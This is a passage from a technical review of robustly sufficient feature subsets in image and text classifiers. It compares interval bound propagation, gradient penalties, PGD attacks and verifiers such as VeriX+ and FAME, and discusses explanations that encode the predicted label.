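This is close to robust masking, with the marked features as the complement. It differs in that people supply the mask, the second loss also uses the correct label, and no term rewards a smaller retained subset.

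Heo and colleagues tried three approximations to the inner maximum. The first adds Gaussian noise to the marked features and averages the loss over several samples, and the second runs seven steps of PGD. Both can miss the worst change. The third, *interval bound propagation*, calculates an upper bound on the loss.

It works by passing ranges through the network instead of single values. For example, a layer might have two inputs, $x_1 = 1$, which is unmarked, and $x_2 = 0.5$, which is marked. Unit A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, unit B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the network outputs "yes" if A − B is positive. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $x_2$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so A lies between 1.1 and 1.9 and B between 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest A minus the highest B is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, which is still positive, so no allowed change to $x_2$ can flip the answer.

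The true score is 1 throughout this range, because $x_2$ cancels. The calculation doesn't account for this because it bounds each unit separately, as if $x_2$ could be low for A and high for B at once. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the lower bound is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, which does not prove that the score stays positive, although the true score never falls below 0.9. Each further layer can loosen the bounds more, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

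Training with these bounds uses a loss computed from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. This pushes the network toward weights that make the bounds both tight and favourable. $\varepsilon$ starts at zero and increases gradually during training. On one dataset, interval training took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 4.9 times for PGD. The same bounds can also help prove properties of trained networks.

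### Why a flat slope at the training points is not enough

An older approach, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises the gradient at the marked features:

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,m)} \|m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\|^2 .$$

If the gradient is zero, tiny changes to these features have no effect on the output. But the penalty applies only at the training points, so the function can still change between them. For example, if the marked feature takes the values 0, 1, 2, ... in the training data, the function $1-\cos(2\pi x_2)$ has zero slope at each of these points but reaches 2 halfway between them.

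Heo and colleagues analyse this for Gaussian process regression, a method that averages over random smooth functions that fit the data. There are two features, and the second is irrelevant. A *length scale* $\ell$ says how far one must move along a feature before the function changes much, and $r$ is the expected value of $1/\ell^2$, so a small $r$ means a smooth function. Even when the slope along the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, their Theorem 1 states that

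$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\ \ge\ 2\delta r\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The way to make this change small is to make $r$ small, which smooths the function along the relevant feature too, because in practice one cannot set the smoothness of each feature separately. The proof uses approximations and hides terms that depend on the labels, so the result is better read as a scaling rule than as an exact lower bound.

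For robust training, Theorem 2 gives an upper limit:

$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)|\ \le\ 2C\,r\,\delta_{max} f_{max}.$$

Here $\delta_{max}$ is the greatest distance from any input to the nearest training point along the irrelevant feature, and $f_{max}$ is the largest value of the function. Every input is within a distance $C$ of one where training achieved a low loss, so $C$ is smaller when the attack covers the region better. The function's slope can't exceed $r\,\delta_{max}f_{max}$, which limits how much the function can change over a distance of $C$. The limit doubles when comparing two arbitrary inputs. If training reaches every input, $C$ is zero and the irrelevant feature has no effect, however rough the function is.

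The comparison slightly favors robust training, because a small $C$ means that training has already succeeded across the region, which is the difficult part in practice. Still, the theorems show a real difference, since a better attack can reduce $C$ without smoothing anything and a gradient penalty has no equivalent. A small experiment with a three-layer network is consistent with this. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between two classes was vertical at each training point, as it should have been, but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it, and interval training produced a nearly straight boundary without any weight decay.

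### When most features are irrelevant

Robust training has its own weakness, which Heo and colleagues demonstrate for training with random noise. In their Proposition 1, a linear model has to predict a number $y$ from $D+1$ features. The first $D$ are irrelevant by decree, but each equals $y$ exactly in the training data. The relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, and the best weights are then

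$$w_{irrelevant} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ each}, \qquad w_{relevant} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

This happens because each irrelevant feature is now a noisy measurement of $y$, and the best way to combine measurements is to weight each in proportion to one over its noise variance. With $K = 10$, the relevant feature has a tenth of the noise variance of each irrelevant one. Its weight is 0.5 when there are 10 irrelevant features, but falls to 0.01 when there are 990. The irrelevant features then get a combined weight of 0.99, because averaging 990 noisy copies removes nearly all the noise.

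On MNIST, SST's complement has about 773 pixels. With that many irrelevant features, the relevant one would get a weight of 0.013. Weaker noise would lower this weight further because the irrelevant features would be more precise. A network trained with random noise can therefore keep relying on weak evidence spread across the complement. The retained subset may pass the noise test even though the prediction comes almost entirely from the other pixels.

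The proposition doesn't apply to an exact attack, whose changes don't cancel out no matter how many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues argue that real attacks are not exact in high dimensions, where the worst change is hard to find. An attack that adds little to its random start would have much the same weakness as noise, so the signs of a weak attack in SST's results matter more.

### Results on images with known shortcuts

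Heo and colleagues tested the methods on datasets where a network can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In their version of Decoy-MNIST, half of each image shows a digit and the other half shows a colour that reveals the label during training but misleads at test time. In Plant, networks have to recognise diseased leaves without using the background. In ISIC, a set of photographs of skin lesions, about half the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group of images, averaged over three runs.

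| Training method | Decoy-MNIST (%) | Plant (%) | ISIC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Noise does much worse than PGD on all three datasets, and worst by far on Decoy-MNIST, where half the image is irrelevant, as expected from the proposition. Combining PGD with a gradient penalty reaches 95.8% on Decoy-MNIST, while neither method alone gets much above 50%.

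The gradients suggest why. The penalty alone made the network almost insensitive to the decoy, with a typical gradient of 0.0023, but it also suppressed the gradient on the digit, which was only about four times as large. Interval training kept the gradient on the digit about 20 times as large as the one on the decoy, but the decoy's was still 6.7. Combining the two methods suppressed the gradient on the decoy while preserving the one on the digit.

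Combining the methods has so far produced a large benefit only on Decoy-MNIST. Heo and colleagues write that the combined methods beat their components on every dataset, but on Plant, PGD alone scored 78.5% and the combination 76.7%. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs, as are most of the gaps between the robust methods on ISIC.

With PGD alone on Decoy-MNIST, accuracy on the worst group depended heavily on the size of the attack. It was 13.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, barely better than ordinary training, but 40.1% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 52.8% at $\varepsilon = 2$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of size 1 can already replace the decoy's colour with any other. An attack of about the size used for SST would leave the colour recognisable, so the network could go on using it. A subset can therefore be robustly sufficient at 0.12 even if the network relies heavily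 on large, obvious features outside it.

A similar gap appeared on ISIC. When Heo and colleagues replaced the coloured patch with the image's average colour, the PGD-trained network's accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2%, and the interval-trained network's fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. The results varied by about 17 points between runs, but both networks still seem to have relied partly on the patch.

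### Flattening the whole region

The natural repair for the gradient penalty is to apply it everywhere the marked features can go. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, do this with a method called R4, which replaces the penalty at the training point with the worst one in the region:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon} \big\| m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\| .$$

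If the gradient on the marked features stays below some limit throughout the region, moving those features by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $d$ times the limit, so the function can't rise by more than that between the training points. As with the attack on predictions, one can approximate the largest gradient in the region with random samples, a PGD-style search or interval bounds.

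The version with interval bounds did best overall. Its worst-group accuracy on Plant was 82.3%, compared with 76.0% for the earlier combination of interval training and a gradient penalty. On a version of Decoy-MNIST with only a small coloured patch in one corner, the two methods scored 94.7% and 88.1%, respectively. On ISIC they were about equal (71.5% and 70.9%), and random sampling scored highest, at 78.2%.

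Ghitu and colleagues also adapted the search to text. They put a name at the start of each film review in the training set, "spielberg" for positive reviews and "jonah" for negative ones. The search then replaced suspicious words with others from a fixed list, choosing whichever raised the gradient most. With ordinary training, the model got almost every review in the worst group wrong. Accuracy on that group reached 64.7% with the gradient penalty and 83.0% with the search, though both varied widely between runs. SST has no fixed list of replacements, because its complement can contain any word.

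They found that when they left weight decay at its tuned value and reduced the share of training images with masks, the accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed. This casts doubt on older results in the field, because weight decay may account for much of the benefit that earlier papers credited to the masks. The interval version of R4 used no weight decay, and it kept its accuracy until almost no training images had masks.

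*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that suppressing the wrong features doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right ones. The network may find another shortcut that nobody marked.

A gradient penalty on the complement would be easy to add to SST, and the Decoy-MNIST results are a reason to try it. However, a strong penalty would probably reduce accuracy on MNIST or force the network to retain many more pixels, because SST's complement there contains nearly the entire digit. When Ghitu and colleagues tested inaccurate masks, masks that were too small did little harm, while masks that were too large did the most because they suppressed useful features along with irrelevant ones.

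## Testing and proving that a subset is sufficient

A single altered image within the allowed range is enough to show that a subset is not robustly sufficient, if it changes the model's prediction. Proving that a subset is robustly sufficient requires ruling out every such image, and the range contains far too many images to try. PGD tries only a few, so when it finds none that change the prediction, one may still exist.

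SST's robust faithfulness figures are therefore upper limits. On CIFAR-10, 90.43% of subsets survived the attack. If the attack stayed inside the ball, the other 9.57% are not sufficient, but the true share of sufficient subsets could be any figure up to 90.43%. The attack is especially likely to miss counterexamples because Bassan and colleagues used the same kind of attack in training, which teaches the network to withstand the images that this attack tends to find.

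### What a stronger attack could find

Suppose that one pixel outside the subset can change by an amount $z$ between −0.12 and 0.12, and that the network's lead over the second-placed class is

$$1 - 200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.11).$$

The prediction flips once $z$ exceeds 0.115. Below 0.11 the lead is constant, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. It finds the flip only if the random start is above 0.11, which happens in about 4% of runs. More steps would not help, but a hundred random restarts would find the flip about 99% of the time. Trying the pixel's highest and lowest allowed values would find it immediately.

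More steps help when the attack is moving in the right direction but stops too early, which could well happen with SST's ten steps of 0.01. Restarts help when the outcome depends on the starting point. If one run has a 10% chance of breaking a subset, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of breaking it at least once. An attack that uses no gradients, such as random search, helps when gradients are flat or misleading. The strictest test would use all three methods and count a subset as sufficient only if none of them breaks it.

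Some evidence suggests that tests without proofs can miss a great deal. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used a verifier to check subsets that Anchors and SIS had found for ordinary networks.

| Dataset | Anchors subsets proved sufficient (%) | SIS subsets proved sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 17 | 6 |

The MNIST experiments in that paper used $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In the SST comparison, about 98% of the Anchors and SIS subsets for MNIST survived an attack twelve times as large. The networks differ, and the verifier uses approximate bounds, so some of the subsets it could not verify may still be sufficient. But the gap is wide enough to add to the suspicion that SST's attack was weak.

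Even very dense sampling can make an insufficient subset look sufficient. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, one version of the search replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. A verifier later confirmed only 31% of the resulting subsets on a credit dataset and 25% on a home-equity loan dataset. The sampled subsets were also smaller than the smallest provably sufficient ones (2.7 features against 3.8 on the credit data). Searching for small subsets probably makes sampling errors worse, because the search keeps releasing features until its test shows that releasing another would make the subset insufficient. If the test underestimates the effect of releasing a feature, the search releases too many.

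### The smallest change that flips the prediction

A pass rate at one $\varepsilon$ doesn't distinguish a subset that barely survives from one that would survive a much larger attack. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, instead measure the size of the smallest change to the complement that flips the prediction:

$$\varepsilon^*_{\bar S}(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_j f(x+\delta)_j \ne \arg\max_j f(x)_j \ \text{ and } \ \delta_S = 0 .$$

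A subset is robustly sufficient at every $\varepsilon$ below this value and at none above it. A companion measure allows changes only to the retained features, and a low value means that small changes to them can flip the prediction. Neither measure needs a baseline. Replacing pixels with a black baseline changes bright pixels more than dark ones, so a test that uses one can favour bright pixels and overlook a dark-coloured dog.

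Computing $\varepsilon^*$ exactly is intractable for modern networks. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because the smallest harmful change can't be larger than one already found. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain size is harmful. Hsieh and colleagues used PGD because verifiers were too slow and often gave much looser estimates.

Many attribution methods rank features without choosing a subset. To evaluate a ranking, one retains the top $K$ features, measures $\varepsilon^*$, and plots it as $K$ increases. The area under the curve,

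$$\sum_i \tfrac12 (y_i + y_{i-1})(x_i - x_{i-1}),$$

summarises the ranking, where $x_i$ is the number of retained features and $y_i$ is the corresponding $\varepsilon^*$. The linear classifier from earlier sections has weights 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and a score of 1.5. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\varepsilon^*$ is 1.5 divided by the sum of the free weights. Retaining features from the largest weight down gives 0.2, 0.43, 1 and 3 for zero to three features, and an area of about 3.03. The reverse order gives 0.2, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.375, and an area of only 0.75.

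The measure can also guide a greedy search for a sufficient subset, which starts with no features retained and repeatedly adds the one that raises $\varepsilon^*$ the most. This search can miss features that matter only together. For example, if changing either of two pixels flips the prediction equally easily, fixing only one doesn't raise $\varepsilon^*$, so neither looks useful.

Hsieh and colleagues therefore propose a variant called Greedy-AS. At each step, it fixes many random groups of the remaining features and measures $\varepsilon^*$ for each group. It then fits a linear formula that predicts $\varepsilon^*$ from which features are fixed. A feature's coefficient estimates its average contribution when added to a random group, which game theorists call its Banzhaf value. In the two-pixel example, half of all groups contain the other pixel, so each pixel gets half the credit for the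 joint gain.

They tested the rankings on 100 random examples per dataset, using the $\ell_2$ norm. The networks were a convolutional network for MNIST, a pretrained ResNet for ImageNet and an LSTM that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. The table gives the area under the curve when the attack can change only the complement, so a higher value is better. SHAP is a widely used method based on game theory, and expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines.

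| Ranking | MNIST | ImageNet | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 31.62 | 2.13 |
| Expected gradients | 93.24 | 26.88 | 1.96 |
| Plain gradient | 88.00 | 27.13 | 1.97 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 18.25 | 1.81 |
| Random order | 64.44 | 17.98 | 1.71 |

Greedy-AS ranks first on all three datasets, but it was designed to maximise this measure, and both the search and the test use PGD. A subset could therefore score well because the attack fails, even if the prediction isn't robust, which is the same problem as with SST's faithfulness. A more independent test keeps the top-ranked features and replaces the rest with random values. Greedy-AS also ranks first on this test, scoring 183.66 on ImageNet against 150.81 for the next best method.

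For SST, it would be useful to report $\varepsilon^*$ along with the pass rate, because networks trained at different perturbation sizes could then be compared on one scale.

### Freeing features with a proof at every step

A verifier can replace the attack in the search. Wu, Wu and Barrett's program VeriX uses one in the deletion procedure from the first section, which tries to free one feature at a time.

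In the paper's nine-feature example, the verifier proves that features 1, 2 and 3 can vary together without changing the prediction, so all three become free. When feature 4 may vary too, the verifier finds an altered input with a different prediction, so feature 4 stays in the explanation. The same test keeps features 5 and 8 and frees 6, 7 and 9. After nine checks, the explanation is $\{4, 5, 8\}$.

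Each retained feature comes with a counterexample at no extra cost. The one for feature 4, for example, changes only features 1 to 4.

When a verifier runs out of time or returns no clear answer, the program keeps the feature. The final subset is still provably sufficient, but it may include features that could have been freed.

Wu and colleagues improved this procedure in VeriX+ with three main changes:

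- **A better order.** VeriX ranked pixels by how much the network's confidence changed when it blacked out or inverted each one. VeriX+ lets each pixel vary within $\varepsilon$ and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first, since they are the least likely to do harm.
- **Batches.** VeriX+ tries to free half of the pixels at once and splits a group further only if the check fails. The result is the same as with one pixel at a time. If every pixel is irrelevant, two checks are enough. In the worst case, the search needs almost two per pixel.
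- **Likely rivals first.** A check has to rule out every other class. VeriX+ begins with the classes the network considers most likely, so a check that is going to fail usually does so early.

The table gives averages for convolutional networks over the first 100 test images, leaving out those that needed no fixed pixels. $\varepsilon$ was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Pixels retained, VeriX | Pixels retained, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
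|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439 | 42 |
| GTSRB | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,898 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10 | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617 | 371 |

On MNIST, the time fell by 90%, mostly because of the batches. The better order had more effect on explanation size, which fell by about 38% on GTSRB. Size barely changed on MNIST, where Wu and colleagues suspect the explanations were already close to the smallest possible. VeriX+ can also use a different search procedure, QuickXplain, which sometimes gives slightly smaller explanations but takes longer.

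The CIFAR-10 explanations still cover 54% of the image at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, while the SST explanations cover 13% of the input at $\varepsilon = 0.12$. This mismatch is similar to the one described earlier for MNIST.

### Proving more with less computation

A verifier's work grows quickly with the size of the network, so *Explaining, Fast and Slow* first tries to prove each claim on a smaller network. It merges neurons that behave similarly and replaces their exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the error this introduces. Anything it proves about the smaller network also holds for the original.

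In the paper's example, a network receives the input $(0,1,1)$ and gives class 2 a score of 46 and class 1 a score of 15. With feature 3 fixed and all three hidden neurons merged, the score for class 1 lies between 4 and 28 and the score for class 2 between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether feature 3 is sufficient. Merging only two neurons narrows the ranges to 8–22 for class 1 and 37–55 for class 2. Class 2 then always scores higher, so feature 3 is sufficient.

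If a proof fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature stays in the explanation. If it doesn't, merging neurons caused the counterexample, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries the proof again. The program eventually arrives at the same explanation as the ordinary deletion procedure.

On the MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 units, the average time per explanation fell from 208 to 122 seconds. It fell from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from about 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. Features that the program hasn't reached yet remain in the explanation, so the faster method also gives smaller explanations when time is short. After 100 seconds on MNIST, explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 using the original network alone.

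Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid checking features in any fixed order. Proving that each feature in a group is harmless by itself is not enough to free them all, because two individually harmless features can flip the prediction together. FAME therefore calculates a limit on their combined effect. For each rival class $i$, it computes $\bar b^i$, which bounds how far that class is ahead of the predicted class $c$ on the original image (a negative number if it is behind), and $c_{i,j}$, the most that feature $j$ can add. FAME can safely free a group $A$ if

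$$\max_{i \ne c}\Big(\bar b^i + \sum_{j\in A} c_{i,j}\Big) \le 0 .$$

For the linear classifier at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the rival class is 1.5 behind, and the features can close that gap by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. FAME would free the two weakest, which close it by 0.75 in total. Freeing the next would raise the total to 1.75, which is more than the gap, so the features with weights 4 and 2 stay in the subset.

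With several rival classes, choosing the largest safe group of features is a knapsack problem with one capacity limit per rival. A greedy method came within nine features of the best solution on average and was 9 to 12 times faster.

In a real network, the bounds are often too loose when every pixel can vary. FAME tightens them by limiting how many pixels can change at once, frees the pixels it can within that limit, and repeats. It can then use attacks to find pixels that must stay fixed. If freeing one more pixel allows an attack to flip the prediction, that pixel is necessary given those already free. An optional final run of VeriX+ makes the explanation subset-minimal.

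| Network | Pixels, VeriX+ | Pixels, FAME alone | Seconds, VeriX+ | Seconds, FAME alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feed-forward | 280.2 | 225.1 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 122.1 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB, feed-forward | 313.4 | 332.7 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 | 322.4 | 185.0 | 7.4 |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations, but its explanations are larger on the feed-forward GTSRB network. FAME is faster on all four networks. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the final VeriX+ run increased the time from 7 to 138 seconds without removing a single pixel on average. Proving that no more pixels can be removed may therefore take much longer than proving that a subset is sufficient.

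They also report the first such explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10. The network, ResNet-2B, comes from a verification competition and is much smaller than SST's ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) allows an explanation to be any logical condition that guarantees the prediction, not just a subset of features. For the four-pixel picture, the condition could be "the upper pixels are together brighter than the lower ones", which no list of fixed pixels can express. To handle deeper networks, the method fixes some internal neurons as active or inactive, which makes the proof easier but can shrink the set of inputs that the explanation covers. The resulting formulas are large and need further processing before a person can interpret them.

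### Models that make proofs easier

In additive models, ranking the features leads to the smallest sufficient subset. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses a verifier to bound each feature's effect until the ranking is clear, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features must be kept. The number of checks on the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

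On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the new method's explanations had 4.0 features and took 36 seconds on average. The usual deletion procedure, with features ordered by sensitivity, kept 16.3 features and took 637 seconds. On home-equity loans, the new method kept fewer features (5.6 versus 9.5) but took longer (318 seconds versus 250).

These models can't represent interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that, in the worst case, allowing even small groups of features to interact makes finding the smallest sufficient subset as hard as it is for general networks. It offers two ways to avoid this difficulty.

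One method uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which each part of the model may use a different value for the same free feature. Suppose two parts share a free feature and contribute −2 and 3 at one value, and 3 and −2 at the other. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction stays the same. Under the stricter definition, both parts could contribute −2 at once, for a total of −4, and the subset would fail. Every subset that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. Across nine tabular datasets, this method was the fastest on eight but gave the smallest explanations on only four.

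The other way is to limit interactions to small, separate groups of features, which keeps the ordinary definition and guarantees the smallest subset. On home-equity loans, explanations averaged 21% of the features and took 12 minutes, compared with 55% and 50 minutes for ordinary deletion.

### Checking the subsets that a network selects

The three kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength and cost:

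| Evidence for a subset | What it establishes for one input | Typical time | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network selected it | Nothing certain | About 0.0001 s on ImageNet, after 80 hours of training | ResNet-50 |
| It survived an attack | These particular changes don't flip the prediction | Ten gradient steps per run in SST | Any network with usable gradients |
| A verifier proved it sufficient | No change within $\varepsilon$ flips the prediction | 5 seconds to almost 3 hours for a full search on images | Small image networks, including ResNet-2B |

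Bassan and colleagues did not run a verifier on SST's subsets. In a related 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues take a formal approach to self-explaining networks, but for graphs.

The MNIST network would be a good place to start because it has only 192 hidden units. The subset is already known, so the verifier could ignore the explanation output. One check per image would test sufficiency. If the subset passed, about 11 more checks would show whether any of its pixels could be removed, compared with 784 for a search from scratch. If it failed, the deletion procedure could try to free pixels in order of their SST selection scores, starting with the lowest.

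In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the deletion procedure took about 0.27 seconds per pixel on the original MNIST network, which has seven times as many hidden units. But that was with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the bounds would be much looser, and an exact verifier might need far more time. Training with interval bounds instead of PGD could make the proofs easier, at least for a network this shallow.

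A verifier would probably leave some images undecided. One could then report the share of subsets proved sufficient and the share that survived the strongest available attacks, which bound the true share from below and above.

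## What a small sufficient subset says about the network

Even a proof that a few pixels are sufficient covers only what happens when the other pixels change in the stated way. The network may still rely heavily on the other pixels staying within those limits, so sufficiency doesn't show that it used the few pixels and ignored the rest.

### What a bounded attack leaves visible

On ImageNet, the average SST subset covers 0.46% of the photograph, or about 230 of 50,176 pixels. The attack can change each of the other pixels by at most 0.12, so the network still receives most of the photograph, and the subset's small size doesn't show that these 230 pixels alone determine the prediction.

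Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a definition that explains why this matters. They call a pattern in the input *robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a pattern of strength $g(x)$, this means

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0,$$

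where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. Suppose a region of the picture has an average brightness of 0.8 in one class and 0.2 in the other. An attack of size 0.12 can bring these averages to 0.68 and 0.32, which a threshold of 0.5 still separates perfectly. A network could take its whole prediction from this region, and a subset with no pixels from the region would still be sufficient. So would the empty set.

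The retained pixels may not be the ones that favour the prediction. For example, a classifier outputs "yes" when $2x_1 + 10x_2$ is above 6.1, and an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ gives 7. An attack of size 0.12 can lower the total by 0.24 through pixel 1 and by 1.2 through pixel 2. Fixing pixel 2, to which the classifier is more sensitive, is therefore enough to preserve the "yes", but fixing pixel 1 is not. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, pixel 1 is sufficient instead, because it is the only pixel that differs from grey. Keeping only pixel 1 gives 7 and the output "yes", while keeping only pixel 2 gives 6 and the output "no".

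Baseline masking removes the values of the complement, so a small baseline sufficient subset is much better evidence that the prediction can come from those pixels. Such subsets also tend to be larger. The MNIST network that Bassan and colleagues trained with black filling kept about 17 times as many pixels as the one they trained with the attack.

### Several sufficient subsets for one prediction

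Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when at least one of two pixels is bright, and in a given image both are. Each pixel is sufficient by itself, because keeping it bright guarantees a "yes" whatever happens to the other. Neither is necessary, because darkening just one leaves the output unchanged. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define a necessary explanation as a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the classification while the rest of the image stays the same. In this example, that set is the pair. If the classifier instead output "yes" only when both pixels were bright, each pixel would be necessary and only the pair would be sufficient. Someone who knows only that pixel 1 is sufficient can't tell whether changing it would change the output, or whether pixel 2 is also sufficient.

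Photographs commonly have more than one minimal sufficient subset. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a search that divides each image into 49 patches and looks for minimal subsets that keep a network confident when the other patches are black or heavily blurred. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports such a search on 5,000 ImageNet images, requiring each subset to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one minimal sufficient subset when subsets could share one patch.

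A fault in the network can go unnoticed if a method returns only one sufficient subset. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) found three minimal sufficient subsets for a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "racket". Two contained part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Anyone who saw only one of the first two would probably have thought the network was working properly.

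Baseline sufficiency isn't monotone, so a subset can also fail when more of the true image is restored. In one example from Kelly and Chockler, a ResNet-50 classifies a few pixels from a photograph of a ladybug as "ladybug", but restoring a handful more (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20) changes the classification to a young newt. In another, a small subset is sufficient for "wash basin" at a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. Matching the original confidence took 82% of the image.

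SST returns one subset per image, and its loss has no term for necessity. Two networks trained from different random weights could select different pixels for the same picture, and each selection could be sufficient for its own network. Some newer methods address these limits. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) learns a mask for tabular data that is meant to be both sufficient and necessary, and *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to recover all the minimal circuits inside a network instead of one.

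### When the choice of pixels reveals the answer

A selector that receives the whole input can classify it first and then signal the class by its choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this with L2X, which trains a selector together with a predictor that receives only the selected features. On MNIST, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit, and the predictor had learned which pixel position stood for which class.

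Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on subset size keeps at most one feature. They call the problem *encoding*.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, illustrate it with a selector for diagnosing pneumonia. The selector looks at all the patient's data and keeps the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if a common cold is more likely. Neither has anything to do with the disease, yet anyone who knows the rule can read off the diagnosis. Say half the patients have pneumonia and a height of 170 cm is equally common in both groups. The height leaves the probability of pneumonia at 50%, but the fact that the selector chose height might raise it to 95%.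 Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if, for some selections $v$ with values $a$ that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on whether the selector chose $v$ once the values are known:

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a ,$$

where $E_v$ is 1 if the selector chose $v$ and 0 otherwise.

The code can be less obvious. In one experiment, each image has a coloured half and two animal pictures. The colour determines whether the upper or lower animal supplies the label, "dog" or "cat". A selector that keeps only the relevant animal leaves out the colour, even though the colour determined which animal to keep.

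Jethani and colleagues test for encoding with EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on randomly chosen subsets so that it cannot learn the selector's code. Under EVAL-X, accuracy on L2X's single pixels fell to 11.4%. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random subsets, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Retraining a classifier on the selector's own masked images doesn't work as a test because the new classifier can learn the code, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) also notes.

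EVAL-X can also be fooled. In the animal experiment it scored the selector that hid the colour above one that always kept the same patch, and REAL-X learned to hide the colour on every image. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the information that the selection adds beyond the selected values, which reversed the ranking. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes another way to fool EVAL-X, on film reviews, by picking words that correlate with the label the model has already predicted. With enough words, these selections matched the model's full accuracy of 92.5%, although the procedure took only predicted labels from the model.

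### Whether SST could encode its predictions

SST could allow encoding because its explanation output depends on the whole image, shares hidden layers with the prediction output, and is trained alongside it. Whether a code would help depends on which values fill the complement.

With black filling on MNIST, a retained background pixel looks the same as a masked one, so a code couldn't use arbitrary positions, as in L2X, and would have to use the strokes. The digits 3 and 8 both have ink at the top and bottom. Suppose the network keeps one white pixel at the top of every 3 and one at the bottom of every 8, and has learned to classify a lone white pixel by its position. Each pixel is then a baseline sufficient reason, because the masked prediction matches the clean one. But ink at the top is equally common in both digits, so the pixel is no evidence for a 3. The clean pass wouldn't prevent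 this, because a complete digit looks so different from a lone pixel that the network can treat them differently.

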